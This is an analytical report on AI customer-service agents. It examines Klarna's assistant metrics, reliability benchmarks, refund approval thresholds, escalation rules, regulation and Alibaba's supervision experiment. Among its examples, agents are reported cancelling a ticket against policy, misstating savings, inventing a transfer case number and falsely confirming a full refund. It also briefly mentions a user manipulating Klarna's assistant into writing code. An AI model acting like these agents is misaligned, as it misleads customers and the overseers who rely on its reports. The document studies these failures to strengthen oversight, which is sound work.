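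The wording has also changed over time. In 2024 the assistant handled two-thirds of service *chats*. In 2025, according to CX Dive, it handled two-thirds of all customer *inquiries*, which seems to include phone calls and emails. LangChain's *How Klarna's AI assistant redefined customer support at scale* (2025) reports that it automated about 70% of *repetitive support tasks*. If repetitive tasks made up 60% of all the work (an invented number), that would be only 42% of the total. These may be three loose descriptions of one statistic, but they don't reliably show whether the assistant's share has grown.

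In February 2025, LangChain, which supplies software for building the assistant, also put its total at 2.5 million conversations "to date". That is very unlikely to be right if the assistant had 2.3 million in its first month, because at that pace the total would have passed 25 million. The figure is probably a year old or a mistake.

A sudden fall in the share of chats the assistant handles would suggest that customers were avoiding it or that it was passing on more cases. A steady share shows much less about how well the assistant is working, because a chat still counts toward the two-thirds when the customer believes a false answer, and a company can raise the share just by making its staff harder to reach.

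Some conversations are also easy to finish without solving the customer's problem. Loris, a software company that sells AI for customer service, tested Klarna's assistant in March 2024. *Our Head of AI puts Klarna’s chatbot to the test* describes how the tester bought something through Klarna and asked the assistant about the order. It replied, in effect, that he should talk to the shop. Loris suspects that a large part of Klarna's contacts are like this, which would help explain how the assistant could handle so many.

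Sending the customer to the shop is often correct, since Klarna only handles the payment. But Klarna does decide some disputes between shops and customers. If the assistant wrongly turned away a customer with a valid dispute, she would argue with the shop instead and might well not come back to Klarna, which would record a short chat that never reached a person.

### Satisfaction "on par" with staff

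Klarna would launch the assistant only if customers were at least as satisfied with it as with staff. This comparison can be badly misleading if the assistant and staff handle different cases.

Suppose a company has 900 chats a week, 600 easy and 300 hard (all numbers in this example are invented). At first, staff handle all of them. Customers rate staff 4.5 out of 5 on the easy chats and 3.9 on the hard ones, because hard cases take longer and more often end in a refusal. Then the company gives the easy chats to an AI agent, and customers rate it 3.9.

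| Invented example | 600 easy chats | 300 hard chats | All 900 chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handle everything | 4.5 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| AI agent takes the easy chats, staff keep the hard ones | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The AI agent and the staff now both score 3.9, so the company can truthfully call them "on par". Yet 600 customers a week get service that they rate 0.6 points lower than before, and the other 300 get no better service. A manager who compared only this week's two scores would miss the decline. Comparing the AI agent's score with the staff's old score for easy chats would reveal it, as would the drop in the overall average from 4.3 to 3.9.

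Klarna's assistant very probably gets the easier cases. Siemiatkowski conceded that it did not resolve many complex queries well, and Orosz found that it transferred anything complicated. If Klarna's customers also tend to give higher marks for easy cases, "on par" would mean that the assistant did somewhat worse on those cases than staff used to. Klarna gave no scores in its announcement, so it is impossible to say how much worse. Klarna also did not explain whether it compared the assistant with staff before the launch or with staff after the assistant had taken over the easy cases.

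Letting customers choose probably also makes the assistant look better than it is. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that "people who choose to interact with the AI chatbot" were very happy with it, but those who distrust chatbots can type "Agent" to reach a person. Staff then receive these customers, plus any whom the assistant has already failed to help, and some will be too annoyed to give a high rating. However, some customers may rate the assistant lower only because it is AI, which would have the opposite effect. T-Tech avoided most of these problems by randomly assigning customers to its new AI agent or its old bot.

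Satisfaction scores work reasonably well for detecting when an AI agent is rude, repeats itself or can't understand the question, but poorly for detecting silent failures. If the assistant wrongly told a Klarna customer that it had postponed her payment, she would rate the conversation weeks before the late fee arrived.

### A quarter fewer repeat inquiries

The 25% drop in repeat inquiries is the most interesting of the launch figures, because customers whose problems remain unsolved have a reason to write again. Klarna attributed the drop to greater accuracy. The news site The Decoder went further and reported it as a 25% fall in the error rate, which is a different measure.

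To see the difference, suppose that staff handle 1,000 chats and give 80 wrong answers. Sixty of those 80 customers notice and come back, and another 140 come back for other reasons, such as a slow refund, which makes 200 repeat contacts. Then an AI agent handles the next 1,000 and gives 120 wrong answers, but it words them so convincingly that only 30 customers notice. Another 120 come back for other reasons. Repeat contacts have fallen from 200 to 150, or by 25%, while wrong answers have risen by half. (These numbers are invented too, and nothing suggests that this is what happened at Klarna.)

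More ordinary explanations could account for Klarna's drop in return visits. TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* suggests that some people may not have wanted to deal with a chatbot again. If Klarna compared the assistant's chats with those of its staff, the assistant would have had fewer return visits anyway because its cases were easier. If it compared all chats before and after the launch, better manuals may explain part of the drop. Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that the old instructions for staff had been poor, and that improving them helped the staff as well as the AI. In that case customers really would be better off, but not only because of the assistant.

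The percentage also comes without a starting rate. A drop from 40% to 30% and a drop from 8% to 6% are both drops of a quarter, but the first means far fewer customers need a second chat.

Klarna also did not say how long it waited for customers to return. This period can change the result a good deal, as it did at T-Tech. Klarna announced its figure when the assistant had been live for one month, so some of the customers it counted had only a few days to come back. According to Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, its average loan lasts about 40 days, so a customer who was mistaken about her due date could easily have found out after Klarna published its results.

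### Two minutes instead of eleven

Siemiatkowski gave Sequoia Capital a convincing reason for the gain in speed. Staff often handle several chats at once, so each customer spends much of the time waiting for a reply. He put the average chat with staff at about 14 minutes, slightly more than the 11 in the announcement, and called the instant replies the assistant's biggest advantage. Orosz always got an answer within 20 seconds. Faster replies are a real improvement for a customer with a simple question, even if the assistant is no more accurate than the staff.

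The 2-minute and 11-minute figures probably don't cover the same mix of problems, because the 11-minute average from before the launch included the long, complicated chats that the assistant now passes on. Unless Klarna adjusted for this, the comparison exaggerates how much time the assistant saves on any particular problem.

An average time can also fall because the AI agent fails to help customers. Suppose that 100 customers start a chat with an AI agent (the numbers are again invented). Seventy get an answer in 2 minutes. Twenty give up after 1 minute. The last ten wait 1 minute for a transfer and then spend 15 minutes with an employee. If the company stops timing at the transfer, its average is 1.7 minutes, and it can advertise "under 2 minutes". If it includes the time with staff, the average is 3.2 minutes. Neither average shows that 20 customers left without an answer.

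Klarna said that customers resolve their problems in under 2 minutes, but its announcement did not define "resolve." If Klarna used a rule like Intercom's, which counts a customer's silence after an answer as success, some of those quick resolutions could be customers who got an unhelpful answer and left.

### Work equal to 700 staff, then 853

In a post on X quoted by The Pragmatic Engineer, Siemiatkowski wrote that outsourcing firms had supplied Klarna with an average of about 3,000 full-time customer service staff. The assistant handled two-thirds of the chats, yet it did the work of only 700 people, or 23% of the 3,000.

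The assistant's chats may have been much easier than those handled by staff. If a full-time employee works 160 hours a month, 700 employees could spend just under 3 minutes on each of 2.3 million conversations. The other 2,300 employees would have about 19 minutes for each of the remaining 1.15 million. The 19-minute figure is certainly too high, because some of those employees must have been busy with phone calls, emails and disputes. Even so, the calculation suggests a large difference between the assistant's cases and everyone else's, which would make the satisfaction scores hard to compare.

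Orosz instead took the figure to mean 700 people *at any given moment*, which would come to 2,100 jobs with three eight-hour shifts a day. That is close to two-thirds of 3,000, and it puts the $40 million saving at a plausible $19,000 or so per outsourced job. Spread over 700 jobs, the saving would be about $57,000 each, which seems a lot for outsourced chat support.

Orosz's reading would leave Klarna with only about 900 outsourced staff. But in May 2025 Siemiatkowski still spoke of "the few thousand human agents" that the company outsourced, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. That number fits better with the simpler reading, in which the assistant did the work of 700 individual employees, while the savings per job fit better with Orosz's. It is hard to tell which reading is right without Klarna's own calculation.

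It is also unclear what period the latest savings figure covers. The original $40 million was an estimate for a single year. In November 2025, Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025) reported that the assistant "has saved the company $60 million". If this is a yearly figure, the saving has grown by half. If it is the total since the launch some 21 months earlier, it is less than the roughly $70 million that the original yearly rate would have produced.

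Fintech Takes, a financial technology newsletter, took Klarna's customer service and operations costs from the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. They were $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. The $37 million fall in 2024 is close to the $40 million Klarna had predicted. But costs had already fallen by $47 million in 2023, before the assistant existed, so Fintech Takes doubts that AI made as much difference as Klarna suggests.

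The argument is good but not conclusive. The staff tool for disputes came before the assistant and may have produced some of the earlier saving. Klarna's business was also growing, so its costs might well have risen in 2024 without the assistant.

Since then the decline seems to have stopped. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Klarna would spend about $216 million a year. These costs rose 2% from a year earlier while active customers rose 7%, so Klarna was still spending less per customer. In the second quarter, however, costs grew 14% and customers only 8%. This budget line covers more than customer service, and the published totals don't show the assistant's separate effect on it.

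Readers probably couldn't tell from figures like these that the assistant was making mistakes, even if it made thousands. If 1% of its conversations contained an error, a hypothetical rate, 2.3 million conversations would produce 23,000 errors a month, or roughly 800 a day. If an employee spent 20 minutes correcting each one, the corrections would take the full-time work of 48 people, and Klarna would still have a net saving of 652 jobs. Errors that nobody noticed would take no staff time, and the consequences would fall entirely on customers.

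### Error rates, review and escalation

Klarna did not give an error rate for the assistant in its launch announcement, its May 2025 statement to CX Dive or its 2026 results releases. It also did not say what share of the assistant's conversations went on to staff, or how many a reviewer checked afterwards. These figures would be the most useful for judging how well people oversee the assistant.

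The fullest engineering account comes from LangChain, a supplier with a product to sell. It says Klarna's engineers can trace what the assistant did step by step, test it on important types of request, and use language models to evaluate the results. LangChain also credits the system with a "significant reduction" in escalations, but gives no number. Escalations could fall because the assistant is solving more problems or because it is keeping cases that it should pass to staff.

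On the November 2025 earnings call, Siemiatkowski told investors that each week Klarna conducted more than 200 customer interviews and visually inspected 5,000 interactions in detail. He said this work produced about 75 findings a week, each describing what was broken and how to fix it, and that Klarna was making about 20 improvements a week. But he presented the programme as a way to improve Klarna's products, and did not say whether the 5,000 interactions included any of the assistant's chats.

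Even if all of them did, they would amount to only about 1% of the assistant's first-month volume. That would still be useful. If the error rate were 1%, a random sample of 5,000 would contain about 50 errors, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 0.3 percentage points. But reviewers would not see more than 5,000 other errors a week, and they would find the 50 only if they checked the system record as well as the text.

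Klarna's annual report defines "customer outcome risk" as harm to customers from what the company does or fails to do, including misleading communications. The board of Klarna's banking subsidiary is ultimately responsible for managing this risk. A false answer from the AI assistant would presumably count, but the definition doesn't show how often that happens.

The two outside tests gave encouraging but limited results. Orosz spent 15 minutes trying to make the assistant invent something and failed. He suspected that Klarna restricted it to approved topics and made it stick closely to official wording. Loris's tester asked about buying a rifle and a live kangaroo, and the assistant refused both requests and explained why. Another user, however, fooled it into writing computer code.

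Short tests like these are good at exposing an AI agent that makes things up all the time, but not at measuring rare errors. If a system gets 1% of questions wrong, a tester who asks 20 typical questions has an 82% chance of seeing no mistakes. Both tests also date from the first weeks after launch, and LangChain's account describes considerable changes to the assistant since then.

Orosz's main complaint was that the assistant did so little. In a post that Ivanova quotes, he called it "basically a filter to get to customer support". This limited role is partly an advantage for oversight, because an AI agent that recites the official documents and hands everything else to a person has few opportunities to invent a policy or promise the wrong refund. But it also limits how much work the agent can take over, so a company under pressure to save money has a reason to let it do more. Klarna has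 not said in its announcements whether it has done so.

### Did Klarna change its mind?

Many news reports in May 2025 described a reversal. Fortune wrote in its headline that Klarna was flipping "from AI-first to hiring people again". The story was easy to believe because Siemiatkowski had told Bloomberg only three months earlier that AI could already do every human job, and the company had disclosed in December 2024 that it had hired nobody for a year. Julie Geller, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told CX Dive that customers had grown frustrated with impersonal service and limited access to people, but the article offers no data from Klarna's customers to support this.

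Klarna's own account was much less dramatic. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "very much still AI-first" and would still not replace employees who left, except for the freelance support staff. The pilot had two people when the news broke. Nordstrom said the new role combined customer service with feedback on Klarna's products, and that the company was looking for well-educated students, professionals and entrepreneurs.

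Siemiatkowski hoped that these freelancers would eventually replace the few thousand people who worked for Klarna through outsourcing firms. So the plan was mainly to replace one group of human staff with another, while the assistant kept handling two-thirds of inquiries. The promise that a customer could always reach a person wasn't new, because he had already told CBS News that it was important to keep that option.

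Later events mostly support the company's account. By November 2025 the assistant's stated workload had risen from 700 jobs to 853. In early 2026 Siemiatkowski predicted that Klarna's headcount would fall from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. That prediction is weaker evidence than it seems, because Klarna doesn't employ its outsourced support staff directly and could hire more of them while its own headcount shrank. The higher service costs in 2026 might equally reflect some extra spending on people or growth. Klarna seems to have changed its plans for human support without giving up on the assistant.

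Siemiatkowski's admission of "lower quality" is harder to dismiss. Within days of that remark, Nordstrom cited faster responses and fewer repeat issues. If quality had fallen, the figures Klarna chose to publish did not show it.

He may have been talking about the human support rather than the assistant, since he went on to say that Klarna would invest in "the quality of the human support". If so, the claim that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with staff is less impressive, because an AI agent can match staff more easily when a company spends too little on them.

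## Setting the agent's limits and the rules for passing a case to a person

Klarna's assistant made few mistakes when outside testers tried it, probably in part because Klarna let it do so little. Any company can deliberately set similar limits. Before an AI agent starts serving customers, someone has to decide which problems it may handle, which actions need an employee's approval, and when a case should go to a person.

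### Choosing the problems

The safest problems to start with are common ones that follow a standard procedure and have an outcome that software can check. At the lamp shop, a change of delivery address qualifies, because a program can compare the customer's record before and after. A question like "Is this lamp safe in a bathroom?" doesn't qualify, because the AI agent could write a fluent but wrong answer and nothing in the shop's database would show the error.

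Gartner (2026) advises companies to start the AI agent on types of problem with a proven high resolution rate, and to add other types only when its performance is reliable. This is sensible as long as companies don't count a customer's silence as a resolution.

Two easy problems can be hard in combination. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents in a simulated bank. In one case, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to raise the limit first. Many agents instead handled the requests in the order the customer mentioned them. A bank that tested disputes and credit limits separately would have missed this error.

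### Testing the same problem many times

An AI agent can handle a request correctly once and get the same request wrong the next time, because language models generate text partly at random and customers phrase things differently. In an example from OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* results page, a simulated customer asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to cancel a plane ticket that the airline's rules did not let it cancel. The model refused in one run, but in another it cancelled the booking and promised a $208 refund.

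Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built the first version of the test, τ-bench, to measure how well and how consistently AI agents serve customers. A language model plays the customer, following a hidden script. The AI agent gets a rulebook and tools for looking up and changing records at an invented shop or airline. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the one a correct agent would have left.

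Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure called pass^k, the probability that an AI agent succeeds in *all* of k attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding all eight times in eight attempts is 0.9⁸, or 43%. For a shop, that is the chance that eight customers with the same problem all get the right result.

To estimate pass^k, testers run each task several times. If the AI agent succeeds in 9 of 10 runs, 36 of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 for that task is 80%. The testers then average the results over all tasks.

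Because of this averaging, a company can't calculate pass^8 by raising an overall score to the eighth power. Suppose an AI agent always completes 90 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 10. Its score on one attempt is 90%, and its pass^8 is also 90%. Raising 90% to the eighth power would give 43%. Real AI agents fall between these two figures.

Several recent papers report both figures. *GRADUS* (2026) gives them for τ²-bench, the second version of Yao and colleagues' test, which adds technical support for phones. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) covers work in customer-records software, *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) covers financial audits, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) covers general business procedures.

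| Test | Model | Success on one attempt | Success on all attempts | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, in *GRADUS* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 82% (of 3) | 73% |
| *CRM-Agent-Bench* | Claude Opus 5 | 83% | 73% (of 3) | 58% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% (of 8) | 5% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 48% (of 20) | 0.03% |

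In the test of business procedures, Claude Opus 5 completed 241 of 507 tasks in all 20 runs, failed 106 every time, and completed the other 160 only in some runs. A company choosing problems for its AI agent could use this breakdown more directly than either percentage, by giving the agent the kinds of task it always completes and giving staff the kinds it always fails. The 160 inconsistent tasks are the most dangerous because they can easily look safe in a short trial.

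A sales demonstration has the same weakness, since a buyer who saw only the best run of each task would choose the less reliable model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 89% of those 507 tasks at least once in 20 runs, compared with 79% for Opus 5. But it completed only 25% in all 20 runs, about half of Opus 5's share.

Scores have risen considerably since 2024, when the best model Yao and colleagues tested, GPT-4o, completed 61% of retail tasks and 35% of airline tasks. It succeeded in all eight of its attempts on fewer than 25% of the retail tasks. Those results are also outdated because the test has changed. According to *Τ-bench*, a wiki-style article on systems-analysis.ru, the test's maintainers corrected 27 airline and 26 retail tasks in 2026, some of which had required actions that the rulebook prohibited. The corrections alone raised airline scores by roughly 14 to 20 percentage points.

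In early December 2026, GPT-5.1 had the highest airline score in OpenRouter's table, at 80%. *GRADUS* reports a score of 88% for Claude Opus 4.5 on airline tasks, but the two figures are hard to compare because a different simulated customer can change the score.

The simulated bank is harder. Its AI agents must search 698 documents, and an average task requires about 19 of them. In March 2026 Shi and colleagues reported best scores of 25.5% for succeeding on one attempt and 13.4% for succeeding on all four. The best score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which tracks newer results, is now 51.3%, for Qwen3.8 Max. The best score has about doubled in less than a year, but the top model still fails in nearly half of its attempts. Better search would not have solved the whole problem, since the best model in the original study reached only 39.7% when the researchers gave it the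 right documents.

A high score on these tests does not show that an AI agent is ready to work for a particular company. OpenRouter notes that an agent that refused every request would pass the tasks where refusal is correct. The original shop and airline tests also leave out fraud checks and supervisor approval. Results from text conversations may also not apply to phone calls. The systems-analysis.ru article cites a test in which a text system completed 85% of tasks, while voice systems completed 31% to 51% with clean sound and 26% to 38% with realistic noise.

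The company has to test the agent on its own problems, with its own rules and in the channel its customers will use. This takes many runs, because an agent that gets a request right 20 times in a row could easily have an error rate of 5%. The company needs about 150 successes without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%. The runs should include different wordings of the same request, because some customers will write "cancel my subscription" and others "end my plan".

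### Which actions need approval

Even for problems that the AI agent handles well, the company may want the software to hold certain actions until an employee approves them. Refunds are the easiest case to calculate. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

Suppose checking a refund costs €3 in staff time, the AI agent makes a mistake in 2% of refunds, and each mistake costs the company the whole amount. Without a check, the average loss on a refund of R euros is 0.02 × R. If the checker catches every error, checking saves more than it costs when 0.02 × R is more than €3, which is true for refunds above €150.

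A checker who catches only half the errors saves 0.01 × R, and the threshold doubles to €300. The general formula is:

threshold = cost of a check ÷ (error rate × share of errors caught × share of the refund lost)

A poor checker therefore makes it rational to check fewer refunds, because looking for errors on refunds between €150 and €300 is no longer worth what it costs. Those errors are still as harmful as before, so the company might do better to improve the check than to raise the limit.

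One threshold for all refunds is probably too crude as well. If the AI agent gets 6% of refunds for damaged goods wrong, the checker who catches half the errors is worth paying for on those refunds above €100. The company needs separate error rates for different kinds of refund, and it can get them only by checking a sample of the small refunds too.

The sum covers only money the company pays out by mistake. If the AI agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer bears the loss, and there is no payment for anyone to approve. A shop that checks large payments but not large refusals therefore protects itself much better than it protects its customers.

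Staff who approve an agent's actions can also miss a wrong statement about a correct action. In one of OpenRouter's tests, GPT-4o mini moved five business-class bookings to economy exactly as the customer asked, then told him he had saved $14,965 when the correct figure was $23,553. An employee who approved the five changes would have seen no error.

Many small errors can add up to a large loss. If an outdated rule leads the AI agent to refund €40 to 5,000 people who are not entitled to it, the company loses €200,000, even though each refund is well below the €150 threshold. A daily limit on total refunds would stop this sooner. A limit for each customer would help against someone who splits a €400 claim into four.

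Averaging the cost of errors makes little sense for some actions. A replacement bank card costs a few euros, but an impostor who receives it can empty the account. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* calculates safety from how often an AI agent breaks a rule and how much harm results, but leaves this figure out of its overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. For the same reason, a bank might require a person to approve every replacement card sent to a new address, or not let the AI agent send one.

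### What should trigger an escalation

The clearest trigger for passing a case to a person is a customer asking for one. Ordinary software can detect most of these requests and act on them before the language model writes another reply.

In a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, 87% called access to a person essential, and only 27% would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Customers don't seem to object to generative AI itself, since half said it makes contacting companies easier. Those unwilling to use it most often said that being able to switch to a person might change their minds.

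People may not behave as they say they would in a survey. For example, 49% said they would have been willing to use a chatbot in their latest contact with a company if it had offered one, but only 7% used one. Gartner attributes this gap to bad past experiences, although some of the companies may not have had a chatbot. Still, the 27% suggests that keeping frustrated customers away from staff can take up more staff time than it saves, because they may refuse to use the AI agent for easy problems it could have solved.

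Repeated failures should also send a case to an employee, whether or not the customer complains. In one of OpenRouter's runs, GPT-4o mini tried to make a booking with payments that did not add up to the ticket price. The booking system rejected the request, but the model resent it dozens of times, until the test reached its limit of 200 steps. A counter in the company's software could have passed the case to an employee after the second identical error. Failures in the conversation itself are harder to count, but software can look for a customer who keeps rephrasing the same question.

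A disputed fact also triggers a handoff to a person if a fresh lookup doesn't settle it. Believing the customer without checking is no safer than ignoring her. Shi and colleagues describe an AI agent that opens a dispute over a transaction and sees that it is still under review. The customer then says the bank has approved all her disputes and asks for the money. Many AI agents went ahead with the request without checking. Such misplaced trust accounted for about 4% of the failures the researchers analysed.

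Signs of vulnerability are the hardest trigger to define. A customer may mention a recent death, an illness or having no money for food, or may seem confused about what she is agreeing to. A language model can look for these signs, but it will miss people who don't mention their situation and flag many who need no special help. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 customers are vulnerable, and the model flags 80 of them along with 5% of everyone else (again, these numbers are invented). Staff would receive 575 cases, but only 80 of them (14%) would involve a vulnerable customer. The other 20 vulnerable customers would stay with the AI agent.

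That trade-off may still be worthwhile. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary conversation with an employee, while a missed case could leave a grieving or frightened person arguing with software about a late fee. But the 20 missed customers are a reason to let every customer reach staff, including those who give no sign of needing to.

The last trigger is an action the AI agent isn't permitted to take, such as a refund above its limit. The software should block the action and send the case to someone who can approve it. If the agent says "I can't refund that," the customer may think the company has refused, when an employee still has to decide.

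### Why the model's own confidence is a weak trigger

If an AI agent's confidence ratings were reliable, the software could simply ask the model to rate its confidence in each case from 0 to 100 and pass every case below, say, 70 to a person.

For this to work, the AI agent has to be less confident when it is wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures this by pairing each success with each failure and counting how often the agent gave the success the higher confidence rating. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give about 0.5. In Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a results table from the same research programme, 13 agents scored between 0.42 and 0.75 on simulated airline conversations, with five below 0.5. The table covers only 26 tasks, so the individual scores are imprecise, but none of the agents came close to a perfect score.

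Some of these AI agents were well *calibrated*, which means that their average confidence roughly matched their success rate. But calibration is not enough for deciding which cases to escalate. An agent that reports 80% confidence in every case and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are the same whether it is right or wrong.

Gartner recommends that AI attempt to resolve a problem only when confidence is high. A company would do better to base that confidence on the AI agent's tested record with the type of problem than on the model's own confidence rating. A low rating can still be a reason to escalate, but a high one should never override another trigger, such as a customer who has asked for a person twice.

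### Confirming that the transfer happened

An escalation rule is useless if the case never reaches staff, as seems to have happened when Meta's AI agent gave a customer a made-up case number. To prevent this, the language model should not announce transfers by itself. It can request one, but the company's ticket system should create the case and return a number, and ordinary software should put that number into the message to the customer. If no number comes back within a few seconds, the customer should get a different message with another way to reach staff, and someone at the company should get an alert.

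Mitchell writes that many suppliers now use a second AI system to check replies before customers see them. The second system can catch a reply that breaks policy, but it needs access to the ticket record to catch a false claim that a case was transferred.

The customer should not have to start again after the transfer, and Gartner advises companies to pass on the information the AI agent has collected. The employee should get the full conversation and the customer's records, not just a summary. If no one is on duty, the company should tell the customer when a person will reply and track whether one does.

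### Disclosure and the right to a person

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. It does not give customers a general right to speak to a human.

Once the Act's duties on human oversight apply, they will cover only the systems it classes as high-risk. Ordinary customer service is not on that list, so an AI agent that tracks parcels or issues refunds falls outside these duties. The list does include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so a lender would have to check the rules again if its support agent began deciding who could borrow.

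Spain's customer-service law, Law 10/2025, goes further. It bars large companies and providers of essential services, such as energy and telecommunications, from relying on automated service alone, and it lets customers ask for a person. Parliament passed it in December 2025 and gave companies a year to adapt, so they have until the end of December 2026 to comply.

U.S. Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. As introduced, the bill would require companies to disclose the use of AI in customer service and to transfer customers to a person in the United States on request. According to Mitchell, a California lawmaker proposed in early 2025 that companies be required to provide human customer service within five minutes. Bills often change or lapse, so a company should check each one's status before planning around it.

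California also has an older law, in force since 2019, that prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. The law probably doesn't cover an AI agent that answers a complaint about a late parcel without trying to sell anything.

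## Watching live conversations and taking over

UltraCart's *AI supervisor*, a guide to software for watching AI agents on the phone, describes the supervisor's job in unusual detail.

### What the supervisor sees

Each live call appears on the screen as a card showing its length, the last thing said and a coloured badge. Green means the conversation is going normally. Amber means replies are slowing down or someone is repeating a question. Red means a long silence, signs of distress or an AI agent stuck in a loop. The software puts the most worrying cards first, and the supervisor can open one to read the live transcript or listen in silently.

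The software works out the badge mainly from the pace and length of the call, and UltraCart warns that the badge is only a hint. It is almost useless against silent failures. In the lamp example, the customer's prompt replies and thanks would keep her conversation green to the end.

Google Cloud's *User guide* describes software that scans every conversation but shows the supervisor only those that meet a rule, such as the customer sounding unhappy. UnofficialSF's *Announcing Live AI Agent Monitoring for Supervisors* describes a similar Salesforce product in which managers write in plain language what should raise a flag, such as frustrated wording, a refund request or a competitor's name.

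Flagging chats by topic is better for finding silent failures than flagging them by the customer's mood. If every refund request were flagged, the lamp chat would appear on the supervisor's screen, but she would still have to check the payment system to see that no refund had gone out. A company could also show supervisors a few random unflagged chats to help them find out what the flags miss.

### Whether to wait, advise or take over

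Supervisors have to read enough of a chat to see why a customer is annoyed, because not every annoyed customer needs a person. UnofficialSF gives the example of a passenger who is cross that her fare includes no checked baggage. The AI agent can sell her the baggage, and a person could do little more. She would need a person if she were cross because the AI agent had misunderstood her three times.

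UltraCart's software also lets the supervisor "whisper" to the AI agent, sending it a private instruction that the customer doesn't hear. The guide recommends short instructions, such as "confirm the order number", over general remarks about the customer's mood. It says one whisper can put most conversations back on course, but gives no figures. The AI agent might also fail to follow the instruction.

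If the supervisor takes over, she can either have the AI agent announce her and leave or cut it off immediately. If the agent hasn't left after about 14 seconds, the software offers to force it off the call. Once she is handling the customer, her screen switches from the grid of calls to her own phone controls. In Salesforce, supervisors instead press a button that sends the chat to another employee. This leaves them free to keep watching, but the customer may have to wait.

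Google Cloud's *Supervisor assist overview* promises better containment rates and flags that let supervisors step in before a customer becomes frustrated. These aims can conflict, because a supervisor judged on containment has a reason to wait a little longer before stepping in. None of the guides, including Google's, report how well supervision works in practice. The best evidence on that comes from Alibaba.

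### How Alibaba tested supervision

Alibaba ran its experiment in August 2024 on Taobao, its main online marketplace. Wang and colleagues analysed 680,676 chats involving 647 independent remote workers, who were paid per chat. For the first two weeks of the month, the workers handled every chat themselves. From 15 to 31 August, 302 of them, chosen at random, supervised an AI agent on some chats and handled the rest themselves. The other 345 continued to work without the agent.

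Alibaba let the AI agent handle only standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of all chats. The company labelled chats in both groups the same way, so the researchers could compare the AI agent's chats with similar ones that people handled alone.

Two monitoring programs produced the alerts. One looked for wording that showed frustration, including doubts about who was answering or whether they were competent. The other looked for customers who changed their request or asked for something the AI agent couldn't do. When either program found a risk, the system handed the chat to the worker supervising it. Workers could also step in without an alert, and whoever took over had to finish the chat.

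As the paper describes them, both programs judged the customer's side of the conversation. Neither checked whether the AI agent's answers were true.

In one chat from the paper, a customer had paid 653 (presumably yuan) for an order and got 598 back. The AI agent replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no issue. When the customer asked about the money again, a worker took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and paid the rest. A customer who hadn't remembered both amounts might have accepted the AI agent's answer.

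### The main results

The researchers measured how each group's results changed between the first two weeks and the rest of the month, then compared the two changes.

| Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts within seven days | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for the AI agent | −15% | +2.3 points | −0.41 |
| All others | −2% | +0.2 points | +0.09 |
| Both together | −3% | +0.3 points | +0.06 |

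The AI agent clearly saved time and lowered ratings on the chats it was allowed to start. The changes in repeat contacts and overall ratings could be due to chance.

The AI agent may well have led a few more customers to contact the company again about the same problem, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it had little effect on repeat contacts. For the chats suitable for the AI agent, their data fit anything from a fall of about half a point to a rise of about five points. When the researchers grouped the results by hour instead of by day, the estimated rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant.

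### Four groups of supervised chats

To see what happened when people took over, the researchers sorted 11,069 supervised chats into four groups. They matched each chat with one that a worker without the AI agent had handled. In each pair, the customers had similar problems and first messages, and the workers had similar records.

| What happened | Number of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
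|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alert: request beyond the AI agent's abilities | 4,879 (44.1%) | +21% | +0.4 points | −0.01 |
| Emotional alert: signs of frustration or doubt | 954 (8.6%) | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor's own decision | 1,362 (12.3%) | +10% | −3.2 points | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 3,874 (35.0%) | −48% | −0.6 points | −0.86 |

(The durations differ from those in the paper, which reads logarithmic coefficients as percentages. That works for small changes but not for large ones. A coefficient of −0.646 means that chats were 48% shorter, not 64.6%, and 0.408 means that they were 50% longer.)

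Staff finished 65% of the chats that Alibaba had picked as suitable for the AI agent. Staff did well when they took over after a technical alert. Customers came back no more often than usual and gave the same ratings as customers who had dealt with a person throughout, though these chats took about a fifth longer.

When supervisors took over after an emotional alert, all outcomes were worse. Takeovers that supervisors initiated themselves had mixed results. Ratings were lower, but repeat contacts may have fallen, though the drop was of borderline statistical significance.

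### Did people step in too late?

Wang and colleagues think the emotional alerts came too late. These alerts tended to arrive late in a chat, when the customer's mood had already worsened, while technical alerts and supervisors' own takeovers came much earlier. A rough calculation from the paper's averages suggests that customers had about seven exchanges with the AI agent before an emotional alert and about three before a technical one.

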